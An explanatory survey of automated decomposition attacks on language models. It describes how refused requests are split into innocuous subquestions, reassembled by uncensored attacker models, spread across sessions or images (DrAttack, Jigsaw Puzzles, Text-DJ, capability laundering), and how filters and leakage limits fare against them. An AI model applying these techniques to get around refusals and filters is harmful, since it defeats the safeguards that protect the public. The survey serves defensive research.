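# Automated decomposition attacks: splitting a refused request into harmless-looking questions

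## What a decomposition attack is

A decomposition attack is a way to get a guarded language model's help with a request the model would refuse. The attacker splits the request into smaller questions that look harmless, asks the model each one separately, and combines the answers into an answer to the original request. In the automated version, which researchers have studied since 2024, a second language model splits the request and usually combines the answers too. The attacker may get what the guarded model's rules are meant to withhold even if the model follows those rules in every reply.

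### Refusals, filters and jailbreaks

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for answering acceptable requests and declining harmful ones. Whether it refuses depends heavily on how the request is worded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's model o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score for the reply. A model trained this way can give general help and withhold operational detail, which makes any single borderline question less useful to an attacker. But both scores cover only one prompt and its reply, so they don't take into account what the same person asked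 in another conversation.

Filters are separate programs around the model. *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes input filters, which check the prompt and can stop the model from answering, from output filters, which check the generated text and can withhold it. Newer systems check the prompt and reply together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter that assesses a reply alongside its prompt while the model is still writing. The researchers built it because some replies look harmless on their own but plainly harmful next to their prompt.

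A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that makes a model give an answer its rules forbid. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes the aim as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. The attacker might present the request as part of a story, encode it, or overcome the model's refusals over many turns, but the attack succeeds only if the guarded model itself gives the forbidden answer.

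*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) calls a safeguard "stateless" if it decides from the current request alone. A stateless safeguard is enough in principle to handle a direct harmful request, but not one piece of a split request, because an honest user could have sent the same words for an ordinary reason. Blocking the piece hurts honest users, and answering it may give an attacker something they need. A better classifier of that one request doesn't help, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell the attacker from the honest user.

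### Split, ask, reassemble

Suppose a family sets up an assistant to help with a surprise party and tells it never to reveal the date. The guest of honour asks for the date, and the assistant refuses. In three new chats, she then asks when the caterer's bill is due (15 June, after the party), which days the hall takes private parties (Saturdays only) and when her cousins land (11 June, before the party). The only Saturday between 11 and 15 June that year is the 13th, so she can work out the date of the party.

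No reply contained the date, and no two replies together were enough to work it out. The helpers often ask questions like these, so an assistant that refused everything about caterers, halls and flights would keep the secret but be useless for planning the party.

In the automated attack, the attacker model does the first step, splitting the request. It has to read the whole forbidden request, so it must be a model that does not refuse. Attackers usually use an open-weight model on their own hardware, with weak refusal training or with the refusals removed. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) uses a modified version of Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, to turn each of 600 harmful requests into exactly five questions.

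In the second step, the attacker sends the subquestions to the target model, which answers them. Each subquestion goes through whatever filters the provider runs. If the attacker opens a new conversation for each one, the target model receives neither the goal nor the other subquestions. Splitting 600 requests into five subquestions each produces 3,000 queries, and each has to look ordinary on its own.

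Reassembly, the third step, usually goes back to the attacker model, which now has the original request and the answers in front of it.

The attack can run over several rounds. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a loop. In each round, the attacker model writes $m$ subquestions and the target model answers them. The attacker model then extracts whatever bears on the goal from each reply and adds it to a running record, which it uses to write the next batch. After $k$ rounds, it answers the original request from the record. The total number of subquestions, $k \times m$, has to stay within the number of queries the attacker can make, and a typical attack in the paper's experiments used six queries. In the party example, the guest of honour learns in the first round that the hall takes parties only on Saturdays, so in the second round they stop asking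 about weekdays and look for facts that distinguish one Saturday from another.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) explains why an attacker would use two models. Many harmful tasks combine a hard part that is harmless with an easy part that is harmful. A strong model with safeguards will do the hard part, and a weak model that doesn't refuse harmful requests can do the easy one. The attacker model's final step may therefore involve much more than combining the target model's answers, because it also does whatever the target model would have refused.

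In the automated version, the weak model proposes three harmless tasks that resemble the forbidden one, the strong model solves them, and the weak model attempts the original task with those solutions as worked examples. This is splitting in a looser sense, since the three tasks are similar to the original more than they are parts of it, but the division of labour is the same. The researchers also test a manual version, in which a person decides on the split beforehand.

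### Where the pieces come back together

Papers use the word "decomposition" for set-ups that differ in where the reassembly happens, and this largely decides which safeguards have a chance.

In some attacks, the attacker splits the wording of the request into fragments, puts them in a prompt, and gets the target model to join them and respond. *DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) parses a request into phrases and adds a harmless example with the same grammatical structure, which shows the target model how the phrases fit together. The guest of honour would be doing something similar if she split "When is my party?" into syllables and asked the assistant to join them and reply. The fragments may get past a check on the prompt, but once the target model joins them, its context contains the whole forbidden question, and its output contains the forbidden answer. Cunningham and colleagues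 found that attacks of this type often became detectable once the model began to respond.

In the original party example, the guest of honour divided the subject matter rather than the wording, and each subquestion was a complete question with its own answer. When an attacker model combines such answers outside the target model's view, the provider's records contain only a few unremarkable exchanges, and the combined result exists only on the attacker's machine. This is a "decomposition attack" in the strict sense. Glukhov, Jones and their colleagues studied it in 2024, and *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) later compared it with conventional jailbreaks.

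An agent, meaning a model that acts on a computer and reads the results, can instead carry out a task one step at a time and ask for help along the way. Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, call their version "capability laundering". A locally run model that doesn't refuse requests keeps track of the goal, issues commands and observes the results. When it gets stuck, it sends a narrow technical question to a stronger guarded model in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. The local model checks the answer and continues. The subquestions don't all have to be planned at the start, because each can depend on the last result. A guest of honour who worked like this might find out which hall it was, look at the hall's public calendar, and only then know what to ask next.

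A decomposition attack is easy to confuse with a multi-turn jailbreak, which also advances by small, innocent-looking steps. The best-known example is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024. It opens with a general question about the topic, then keeps asking the target model to build on its previous replies until the last one contains what the model would have refused to write at the outset. The steps have to share a conversation because the method exploits a model's tendency to follow the pattern of recent text, especially text it generated itself. In the party example, the guest of honour would ask about parties in general, then about this one, and keep building on the assistant's replies until it named the 13th.

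The 2024 paper by Glukhov and colleagues distinguishes decomposition attacks from payload splitting, which cuts up a request's wording, and from multi-turn jailbreaks. Those two methods need the target model to produce a forbidden text, so an output filter could stop them, though in practice it can miss the text. When Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak, by hand against Google's Gemini Pro, the attack succeeded on all ten tasks and the service's output filter stepped in on only two. In a decomposition attack, the attacker combines the answers outside the target model's view, so even a perfect output filter may have no forbidden text to inspect.

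Some papers draw the boundaries between these terms differently. For example, *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) classifies multi-turn jailbreaks as payload splitting. Checking who combines the pieces is therefore more reliable than going by the label.

### Origins

Breaking a hard question into simpler ones is an ordinary technique. Li and colleagues cite several papers, most of them from 2022 and 2023, in which language models answered complex questions more accurately and in more detail when the questions were split into simpler ones. Glukhov, Han and colleagues compare their attacker model to a problem-solving agent that works this way. Unlike such an agent, the attacker gets its answers from a model that would refuse the whole question.

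Payload splitting came from computer security, where attackers had long cut malicious programs into pieces that each passed the defences. Kang and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023. They had noticed that a model good at following instructions can store pieces of text under names and join them, as a program can, so the model itself can rebuild a request that arrives in parts.

The modern attack began as an argument in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), which proposed "mosaic prompts". A forbidden text $w$ consists of parts $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and a structure $S$ that determines how the parts combine: $w = S(\{e_1, \dots, e_n\})$. A user who knows $S$ can ask for each part in a separate context. A filter that checks one part has no access to the others or to $S$, so it cannot determine what the part is for. In a footnote, the paper credits Isaac Asimov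 with an earlier version of the idea, in which robots that are each forbidden to harm people jointly poison someone because each performs one act that appears innocent.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged as a weak point that the user has to know the structure and which permitted questions will produce the parts. For example, every model will recite the alphabet, and every forbidden text consists of letters, but the letters only help someone who already has the text. The argument therefore shows that a filter on single outputs cannot guarantee safety, but not that a given attacker can find a useful split. They thought the practical risk would need to be judged case by case. They wanted developers to treat the matter as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of hoping for a better classifier.

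The attacks of 2024 used a model to work out how to split a request. In February, Li, Wang and colleagues automated the process with GPT-4 splitting the prompt and the target model still reassembling it. Jones and colleagues used weak open-weight models both to propose subtasks and to assemble the final result. Glukhov, Han and colleagues contributed the looped algorithm, the term "decomposition attack", and a measure of how much the target model's answers raise the attacker model's confidence in the correct answer.

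### Getting answers and gaining a capability

Suppose one of the cousins, who already knows the date from his invitation, asks the assistant the same three questions and works out from the answers that it is the 13th. Anyone grading the result would record a successful attack, even though he learned nothing from it.

Language models raise the same difficulty, because the attacker model is a competent model without refusals and may already know much of the answer. Brown and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak template on the chemical, biological and cybercrime portions of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and most models, including weak ones, scored above 80%. A decomposition attack that succeeds on such requests may therefore add very little to what a weak model can do alone. For this reason, they count only uplift, which is the attacker's success rate with the target model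 minus the weak model's success rate on its own. Russinovich and colleagues, in the 2026 work on agents, likewise test whether the attacker model can complete a task with the stronger model's help that it fails without that help in an otherwise identical set-up.

Counting harmful answers can also understate what an attacker gained. A grader that looks only at the target model's answers may find none that are harmful, even when a decomposition attack has given the attacker a working result that neither model would have produced alone. An attack success rate, high or low, does not by itself establish whether anyone can now do something they could not do before.

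## The theory of inferring a forbidden answer from permitted ones

The main theory of decomposition attacks comes from *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, the 2024 paper in which Glukhov and colleagues described the looped attack. They use their measure of the attacker's gain in confidence to derive a limit that a provider could try to enforce, and they work out how much less useful the model would be to honest users under that limit.

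### Two kinds of attacker

A security adversary wants the target model to produce a forbidden output. In the theory, each prompt has a set of forbidden outputs, and the attacker scores 1 if the model's reply is in that set and 0 if it isn't. A model is secure if no prompt lets the attacker score 1. Jailbreaks are attacks of this kind, and so are prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

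An inferential adversary tries to become more confident of the answer to a forbidden question, using any output that helps. In the party example, the assistant counts as secure because all three replies to the guest of honour score 0, but she still works out the date.

Privacy researchers faced this problem earlier. Organisations removed names from datasets before publishing them, but analysts identified people by combining the remaining details with information from elsewhere. Differential privacy, the best-known response, adds random noise so that no single person's data can change the published results by much. Glukhov and colleagues look for a similar guarantee about forbidden knowledge that holds for a whole collection of replies.

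### Measuring the leak

They call their measure impermissible information leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \times \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities the attacker gives the correct answer before and after the attack. Suppose the guest of honour knows only that her party is on one of the four Saturdays in June, so she gives the 13th, the correct date, a probability of 0.25. After a few answers from the assistant, she gives it 0.9. The leak is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) If she became certain of the date, the leak would be ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. The cousin who read the date on his invitation starts and ends at a probability of 1, so his leak is zero whatever the assistant replies.

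The logarithm alone is a standard quantity called pointwise mutual information. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. But the first rise gives an attacker an answer to act on, while the second still leaves them with almost no idea. Multiplying the logarithm by the final probability accounts for this difference, giving leaks of 1.98 nats for the first rise and 0.02 nats for the second.

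A provider that sets a limit in advance doesn't know which replies the model will give, so the theory averages the leak over the possible replies. It also adds up the leak over forbidden answers only, whereas ordinary mutual information counts every change of belief. If the replies convinced the guest of honour that the party was on the 20th, mutual information would show a large leak even though the secret was safe.

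### Limiting the leak over many questions

An information censorship mechanism is any device between the model and the user that keeps the expected leak at or below $\varepsilon$ nats. This limit must hold for every set of $k$ queries and every attacker belief in an agreed collection, including the most revealing queries from the best-placed attacker.

Nobody can check every set of $k$ queries, because the number of combinations is far too large. Glukhov and colleagues therefore start from a mechanism that limits the leak from one query to $\varepsilon$, and state a composition theorem for $k$ of them:

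$$\text{total leak} \le k\varepsilon + \text{terms for dependence between the answers}$$

The extra terms measure how much the answers still reveal about one another once the secret is known. They are zero if the secret determines each answer, or if the answers are independent of one another given the secret. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that in these cases leakage simply adds up across queries.

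However, the theorem fails in some simple cases. Suppose the guest of honour has narrowed the party down to 6, 13 or 20 June, all equally likely, and the only forbidden answer is the true one, the 13th. She asks whether the hall is free on the 6th. From her point of view, there is a two-thirds chance that it is, which would raise her belief in the 13th from 1/3 to 1/2. Otherwise the party is on the 6th, and her belief in the 13th falls to zero. The expected leak is 2/3 × 1/2 × ln 1.5, or 0.135 nats. Asking about the 20th leaks the same amount, so the two leaks add up to 0.270. But if she asks both questions, there is a one-third chance that the hall is free on both days and she becomes certain of the 13th. The expected leak is 1/3 × ln 3, or 0.366 nats. This exceeds the theorem's limit, which is only 0.270 because the date determines both answers and the dependence terms are therefore zero.

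The last step of the proof is wrong because it sums over all possible answers, although the measure counts only the forbidden ones. The theorem fails in exactly the situation a decomposition attack tries to create, where each reply rules out a little and the last one determines the answer. With ten possible dates and nine questions of this kind, the true expected leak is 0.230 nats, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.095.

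There are two ways to repair the result. The provider could limit ordinary mutual information, for which the theorem holds, but that would also suppress harmless conclusions. Or it could make sure that $\varepsilon$ covers every belief the attacker might reach along the way. Once the guest of honour has ruled out the 6th, asking about the 20th leaks 0.347 nats on average, so $\varepsilon$ has to be at least that large, and the limit for two queries is at least 0.693. This version also covers attackers who choose each question after reading the previous answer. The original theorem assumes the questions are fixed in advance, even though the attacker in the same paper writes the second batch after reading the replies to the first.

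Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, ask how many queries an adaptive attacker needs. If each reply leaks at most $I$ bits about the target, their theorem puts the minimum at $\log_2(1/\delta)/I$ queries to reduce the chance of failure to $\delta$. This bound can't hold for every target, because one question that settles a yes-or-no secret leaks one bit and leaves no chance of error, yet the formula gives a minimum of about ten queries for an error rate of one in a thousand.

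The paper's experiments are better evidence. Across seven models, adaptive attackers needed roughly half as many queries when each reply leaked twice as much information. They needed about a thousand queries if they saw only the answer's text, about a hundred if they also saw the model's token probabilities, and a few dozen if they saw its full reasoning. The attacks were jailbreaks, extraction of hidden instructions and recovery of deleted training text, so it's an open question whether the same relation holds for decomposition attacks.

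### Randomised response

To show what a censorship mechanism could look like, Glukhov and colleagues adapt a survey technique that protects respondents by adding chance to their answers. For each query, the mechanism returns the model's real reply with probability $t$, and otherwise returns something uninformative such as an empty string. The probability is

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{worst-case leak from one query}},\ 1\right)$$

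If an uncensored reply leaks at most 1 nat on average and the mechanism lets through one reply in ten, the expected leak is at most 0.1 nats.

Suppose a provider allows a total leak of 0.05 nats. For the guest of honour with four possible Saturdays, that would raise her belief from 0.25 to about 0.30. If she can ask 20 questions and the answers are independent in the sense the theorem requires, each may leak 0.0025 nats. If a type of question leaks 1 nat in the worst case, $t$ is 0.0025, so the mechanism may answer it once in 400 times.

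Even this severe rule only limits an average. An attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 4.9% chance of getting at least one real reply, so out of a thousand such attackers, around 49 get a full answer to something and the rest get only empty strings. A low average may not be enough protection if one person could do serious damage with the secret. The limit also depends on the attacker stopping at 20 attempts, which is hard to enforce against someone with many accounts.

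### What honest users lose

The empty replies are useless to honest users too. Glukhov and colleagues prove that randomised response reduces the expected usefulness of a reply to exactly $t$ times its former value. In the example, this would leave honest users with 1/400 of the original expected usefulness.

As the paper defines it, $t$ depends on the worst case over all possible queries, so the same answer rate applies to every question. The assistant would ignore 399 out of 400 requests for a bread recipe because some other question could reveal the party. A provider could set a separate rate for each type of question, but it would then have to work out which questions leak information, and a filter on single requests can't do that reliably.

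The paper's second theorem covers every mechanism that keeps the leak from a query within $\varepsilon$. It treats an honest user as someone who also wants information, and limits what they can learn from a reply to the sum of three amounts:

- the permitted leak, $\varepsilon$;
- whatever would remain uncertain about the user's question if they already knew the answer to the forbidden question;
- whatever the reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

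A caterer who needs to know when to deliver the food for a party can learn little without the secret party date leaking. The two dates are the same, so no uncertainty about the delivery date remains once the party date is known. Someone who asks what flavour the cake is can learn a great deal without the date leaking, because knowing the date wouldn't tell you the flavour.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that effective defences will "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". The theorem supports this where honest and malicious users need the same facts. Where their questions are unrelated, the theorem does not rule out a defence with almost no loss of utility for honest users, but it doesn't provide one, and randomised response with a single answer rate certainly isn't one. How much utility honest users must lose therefore depends on how far their questions overlap with the dangerous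 ones, which has to be measured.

### Whose beliefs, and which questions

To calculate the leak, a provider has to know what the attacker believed beforehand. Suppose the assistant reveals that the cousins land on 11 June, before the party. A guest who had narrowed the date down to 6 or 13 June now knows it is 13 June, and the leak is 0.69 nats. A guest who thought it could be any Saturday that year still has 29 possible dates, and the leak is about 0.02 nats.

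In the paper's experiment, the researchers could infer these beliefs from an attacker model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers. A provider can't do that with a stranger, so it has to plan for the best-informed attacker it considers plausible. The better informed that attacker is, the more a single reply can leak and the fewer replies the mechanism can allow.

The provider also needs the worst case over all queries, which it can't find by trying them all. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, cite the leakage measure in a survey of results about the limits of checking AI systems. They prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. An algorithm can decide this if memory and running time are limited, but the problem belongs to a class with no known efficient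 algorithm. These theorems are about programs, so they don't rule out a usable estimate of how much a reply leaks. An overestimate would be safe, but it would reduce the answer rate further.

The calculation becomes manageable when the secret is a known item in a known place. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that helps users with private documents and keeps a "leakage ledger". Each answer has a budget in nats. As the system produces the answer, it measures how far the probabilities at each position diverge from a reference distribution and deducts that amount from the budget. The total stays within the budget whatever the answer's wording, a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average over empty and full replies.

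A random six-digit code contains about 13.8 nats of information. With a budget of 4 nats per answer, the chance of guessing the code from one answer is at most 34%. But budgets add up here too, so four answers can reveal up to 16 nats, which is more than the code contains, and the limit no longer protects it.

*PlanTwin* (2026) uses a cruder version for agents that plan with the help of a cloud model. It weights each field of private data by a judgement of how identifying it is, adds up the weights of the fields the cloud model has received about each object, and blocks further disclosure when the total reaches a threshold. The paper describes this as a practical rule without a full information-theoretic guarantee. Neither system has to predict what a stranger might want to build from general knowledge, so their success wouldn't carry over directly to a public chatbot.

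### Refusals that leak

Randomised response also assumes that an empty reply reveals nothing. This is reasonable if a coin flip decides whether to answer, because the coin doesn't depend on the secret, but real refusals depend on the content. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that replies "I cannot provide that information" in one case and "I'm sorry, I don't know" in another. An attacker may be able to infer from the difference whether the model has the information.

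Models can also give away a secret by avoiding it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a number, then gave them ordinary, unrelated requests. The researchers trained small models to guess the number from the replies, using examples from the same setup with numbers they had chosen themselves. All eight commercial models refused every direct request for the secret, but the best attack recovered a four-digit number exactly from Claude Opus 4.6's replies to harmless requests in 82% of cases.

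The researchers attribute much of this to "suppression", a model's tendency to avoid the protected value. If an assistant never uses the number 13 when it makes up example dates, that omission suggests 13 may be the value it is hiding. Across the eight models, more suppression was associated with more leakage. A longer and stricter confidentiality instruction increased the leakage, with accuracy per digit on Opus rising from 5% with a terse instruction to 64% with a detailed policy. The effect isn't universal, as two of the models never leaked more than chance at four digits or beyond. The attacker also has to know how long the number is.

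Holtzman (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found something similar in stories. Five leading models had a secret word in their instructions and never wrote it, but it influenced their topics and imagery enough for guessers to do better than chance, with accuracy as high as 79%. When told to hide the word, the models wrote about conspicuously different things, which was also detectable. Short jokes leaked nothing, apparently because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was.

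Both studies concern secrets in a model's instructions, like the party assistant's. Most research on decomposition attacks concerns general knowledge from training, where nobody has shown the same effect. Even there, a provider can't assume that a refusal or a careful reply leaks nothing without measuring it.

A refusal can also help the attacker without revealing anything about the forbidden answer, in which case a measure of leakage in nats would score it as zero. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, an automated attacker varied the wording and presentation of its requests and learned only whether the service allowed or blocked each one. It succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that stuck to one style.

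### Belief and ability

Picking the right answer from four options is much easier than making something that works. An attacker could become almost certain of a fact and still lack the skill to use it, or could get working code without becoming more confident of anything. The multiple-choice questions in Glukhov and colleagues' experiment are also a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the specialists involved in the dataset did not consider them explicitly dangerous.

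*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* counts what the attacker has obtained and makes no use of beliefs. Each protected task requires specific pieces of working code, and the attacker succeeds after receiving all of them. The service can stop a task by withholding just one piece, but in the hardest case it can't do so without also refusing honest users who want the same piece.

The cheapest strategy is to pick, for each task, the piece that the fewest honest users want. Let $D$ be the number of honest requests for those pieces, added up over all tasks, and let $B$ be the number of honest requests the service is prepared to refuse. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest attack success rate that any defence can achieve is

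$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

The researchers' dataset has 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces, and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. $D$ is 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean refusing 17.5% of the honest requests. If the service will refuse only 1% of them, the attacker succeeds at least 94% of the time. With five attempts at each piece, the paper's formula for retries gives almost 99%. A service that can recognise its regular honest users can do better.

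This is a far milder trade-off than answering one question in 400, because the defender knows in advance which tasks to protect and what they consist of. The theorem also treats success as all or nothing. An attacker who obtains four pieces out of five and can write the fifth without help still counts as having failed, because the theorem assumes that obtaining all the listed pieces is the only way to complete the task.

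## Experiments in which the target model reassembles the pieces

Attacks in which the target model reassembles the pieces are easy to test, because they succeed only if that model writes the forbidden answer itself. Researchers split a set of harmful requests, send the pieces to the model, and have a judge (a person or another model) decide which replies are harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get a harmful reply.

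### Splitting a sentence by its grammar

DrAttack grew out of a test of two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, in which Li and colleagues measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with a refusal. The probability was high when a harmful request was written as a normal sentence, and much lower when it was split into separate phrases.

A target model that is openly asked to join the phrases tends to recognise the request and refuse, so DrAttack relies on a harmless parallel example. GPT-4 writes this example by replacing some of the phrases with innocent ones. If the guest of honour wanted the assistant to "list the people / invited to / my party", she would first show it how to handle "list the books / stored in / my office". The attack also tries synonyms for individual phrases.

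The choice of parallel example greatly affects the attack's success rate. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack succeeded 75% of the time with a closely matching example and 43% of the time with an unrelated one. The synonym search alone succeeded 3% of the time.

Human raters counted 80% of DrAttack's attacks on GPT-4 as successful, compared with 15% for the best of six earlier methods, which gave DrAttack its widely quoted lead of 65 points. An automated judge counted 63% as successful. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to replies that gave harmful content and then added a disclaimer, which the judge wrongly counted as failures. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because on the smaller Llama 2 model the judge counted more successes than the human raters did (50% against 37%). On Claude 2, the human raters counted only 26% of the attacks as successful.

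Later tests with the same code found much lower success rates. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DrAttack on 417 harmful requests and measured 12% on GPT-4 Turbo, 36% on GPT-4o and 14% on the same small Llama 2 model. They used a different set of requests, and GPT-4 Turbo is a later model than the GPT-4 used in the original test. The 80% is best read as a result for one model in one set-up.

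### Splitting a question across turns

In *Jigsaw Puzzles*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) spread a single question over several messages. GPT-4 picked out the words most likely to trigger a refusal and cut each into two meaningless groups of letters. The target model received one piece per message, then joined them and answered on a signal. An opening message explained these rules, told the model not to write out the rejoined question, and dictated how its answer should begin.

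The paper reports an average success rate of 93.76% on five models, but a question counted as a success if any of five attempts worked. The average for a single attempt was 77%.

The researchers also ran a control in which they sent the same opening message and then the unsplit question. The table gives success rates per attempt.

| Target model | Plain question | Opening message, whole question | Opening message, split question |
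|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.04% | 37.8% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6% | 27.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.9% | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 6.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.0% | 61.6% | 86.6% |

Splitting the question added about 60 points on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 but about two on GPT-4 Turbo, where the opening message was already a working jailbreak. A reader who compared only the first and last columns for GPT-4 Turbo would credit the split with the opening message's effect.

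GPT-4o refused far more often when the researchers let it write out the rejoined question before answering, apparently because the complete question was then in its context. The attack's success rate also fell from 67% to 11% when all the pieces arrived in one message. These results suggest that the attack depends on the model working out the question without recognising it as one to refuse. A weak model may fail to work out the question. GPT-4o mini sometimes joined the pieces wrongly and answered something irrelevant.

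A standing instruction that warned GPT-4 about split questions helped a little, lowering the attack's success rate from 92% to 76% on a separate set of 50 requests, with 15 attempts at each.

### Splitting a request across images

In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked models that accept images as well as text. Their method, Text-DJ, uses a small open-weight model to split the request into three subquestions. Each is a complete question, as in a strict decomposition attack, but the target model receives all three together. The attacker turns each subquestion into a picture of text, places the pictures in a grid with nine trivia questions, and asks the target model to address the three subquestions at once.

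The researchers used 750 harmful requests to compare leaving a request whole with splitting it into two or three subquestions. They tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model.

| Target model | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 12% | 38% | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 9% | 38% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 22% | 55% | 58% |

Splitting the request into two subquestions produced most of the gain. A third added 3 to 15 points, and the researchers stopped there because adding more brought no improvement.

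These numbers probably overstate how often the attacker got an answer to the original request, because the judge decided whether a reply was unsafe, which is a looser test. In the paper's worked example, one subquestion still refers openly to a crime, so an unsafe reply to that subquestion alone could count as a success. More subquestions may simply give the model more chances to write something unsafe.

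Putting the text in pictures mattered about as much as splitting it. When the method sent everything as ordinary text, success fell to 12–20%. Chen and colleagues also credit the trivia questions with distracting the model. This fits the results for the two smaller models, where success dropped to about 30% without trivia, but not for the largest, where it barely changed (57.6% with trivia, 56.5% without). Against commercial models, the full attack succeeded on 44% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 59% to GPT-4o mini and 64% to GPT-4.1 mini.

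Input filters did little to stop the attack. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the image grids, and GuardReasoner-VL-7B, a larger filter that reasons about images before deciding, lowered the attack's success rate by only 3 to 9 points. The researchers did not test a filter on the replies, even though their judge found many of them unsafe.

### Filters that read the reply

An output filter does nearly the same job as the judges in these experiments. The judge for Jigsaw Puzzles was Llama Guard 3, a model designed to be used as a filter, so every success in the table above is a reply that a filter model classified as harmful. Unlike a filter in use, though, it was given the plain question to compare with the reply. A filter that received only the fragments would have to rejoin them first.

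The protection this gives depends on the filter. Li and colleagues applied OpenAI's moderation service to the replies that DrAttack produced, and the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time. They also argued that commercial providers rarely filter outputs because users would have to wait until the whole reply had been written and checked. That objection is much weaker now, since filters like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe check the reply as the model writes it.

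Xin and colleagues tested several filters on GPT-4o's inputs and outputs and measured how many DrAttack attempts passed both checks. About half got past OpenAI's moderation service, 17% got past Llama Guard, and 3% got past OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used as a filter. These shares include failed attempts, so multiplying them by the 36% success rate wouldn't give the share of attempts that both worked and escaped detection. With o3 as the filter, that share is at most 3%.

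The o3 filter flagged 96% of the prompts before GPT-4o had answered anything. A capable model that reads the whole prompt and checks it for harmful intent can usually recognize the request despite the split. However, each check took about seven seconds, and o3 also flagged 14% of harmless requests on similar topics, compared with 6% for Llama Guard. Another filter, PromptGuard, stopped every DrAttack attempt on GPT-4o, but it also flagged every harmless request.

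DrAttack was not built to defeat output filters, but an attacker who expects one can ask for a disguised answer, for example one that replaces the names of chemicals with innocent words. Cunningham and colleagues' filter can use the prompt to help decode such a reply. They paid people to attack it and found 2 serious failures in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older pair of separate input and output filters. That is about half the rate, but the older rate would produce only about four failures in 226,000 queries, so the difference could easily be chance. The counts also cover every kind of jailbreak the attackers tried.

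Disguising the reply can make it worse. Cunningham and colleagues used difficult multiple-choice science questions to test two attacks that both split the request and disguised the output. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

A provider shouldn't rely on that loss to limit the damage. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that the loss shrank as the models became more capable. At its longest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all of them, although performance still tended to drop on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. The measurements cover jailbreaks in general, so they are only indirect evidence about split requests. Most of the 28 also failed to get past the filters Anthropic used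 in production, so they would be no use to an attacker there even if they preserved the quality of the answers.

### Results on newer models

DrAttack still worked on most models of 2025. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, included it in a comparison of 37 attacks on 20 models, and it succeeded on more than half of the requests for 16 of them. The range was very wide:

| Target model | DrAttack success rate |
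|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 89.5% |

The difference between these figures and the 12% that Xin and colleagues measured on GPT-4 Turbo doesn't show that newer models are easier to fool. The two groups used different requests and judges, and Wang and colleagues had a much newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, prepare the attack prompts. Comparisons within Wang and colleagues' experiment are more reliable. DrAttack's success rate was 22 points lower on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-5.1, and most of the other attacks were less effective too.

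Wang and colleagues did not add an output filter to their test pipeline, so the results give little evidence of how well DrAttack would work against a service with a good one. Filters that detect garbled text wouldn't help much, because DrAttack's prompts read almost like ordinary prose.

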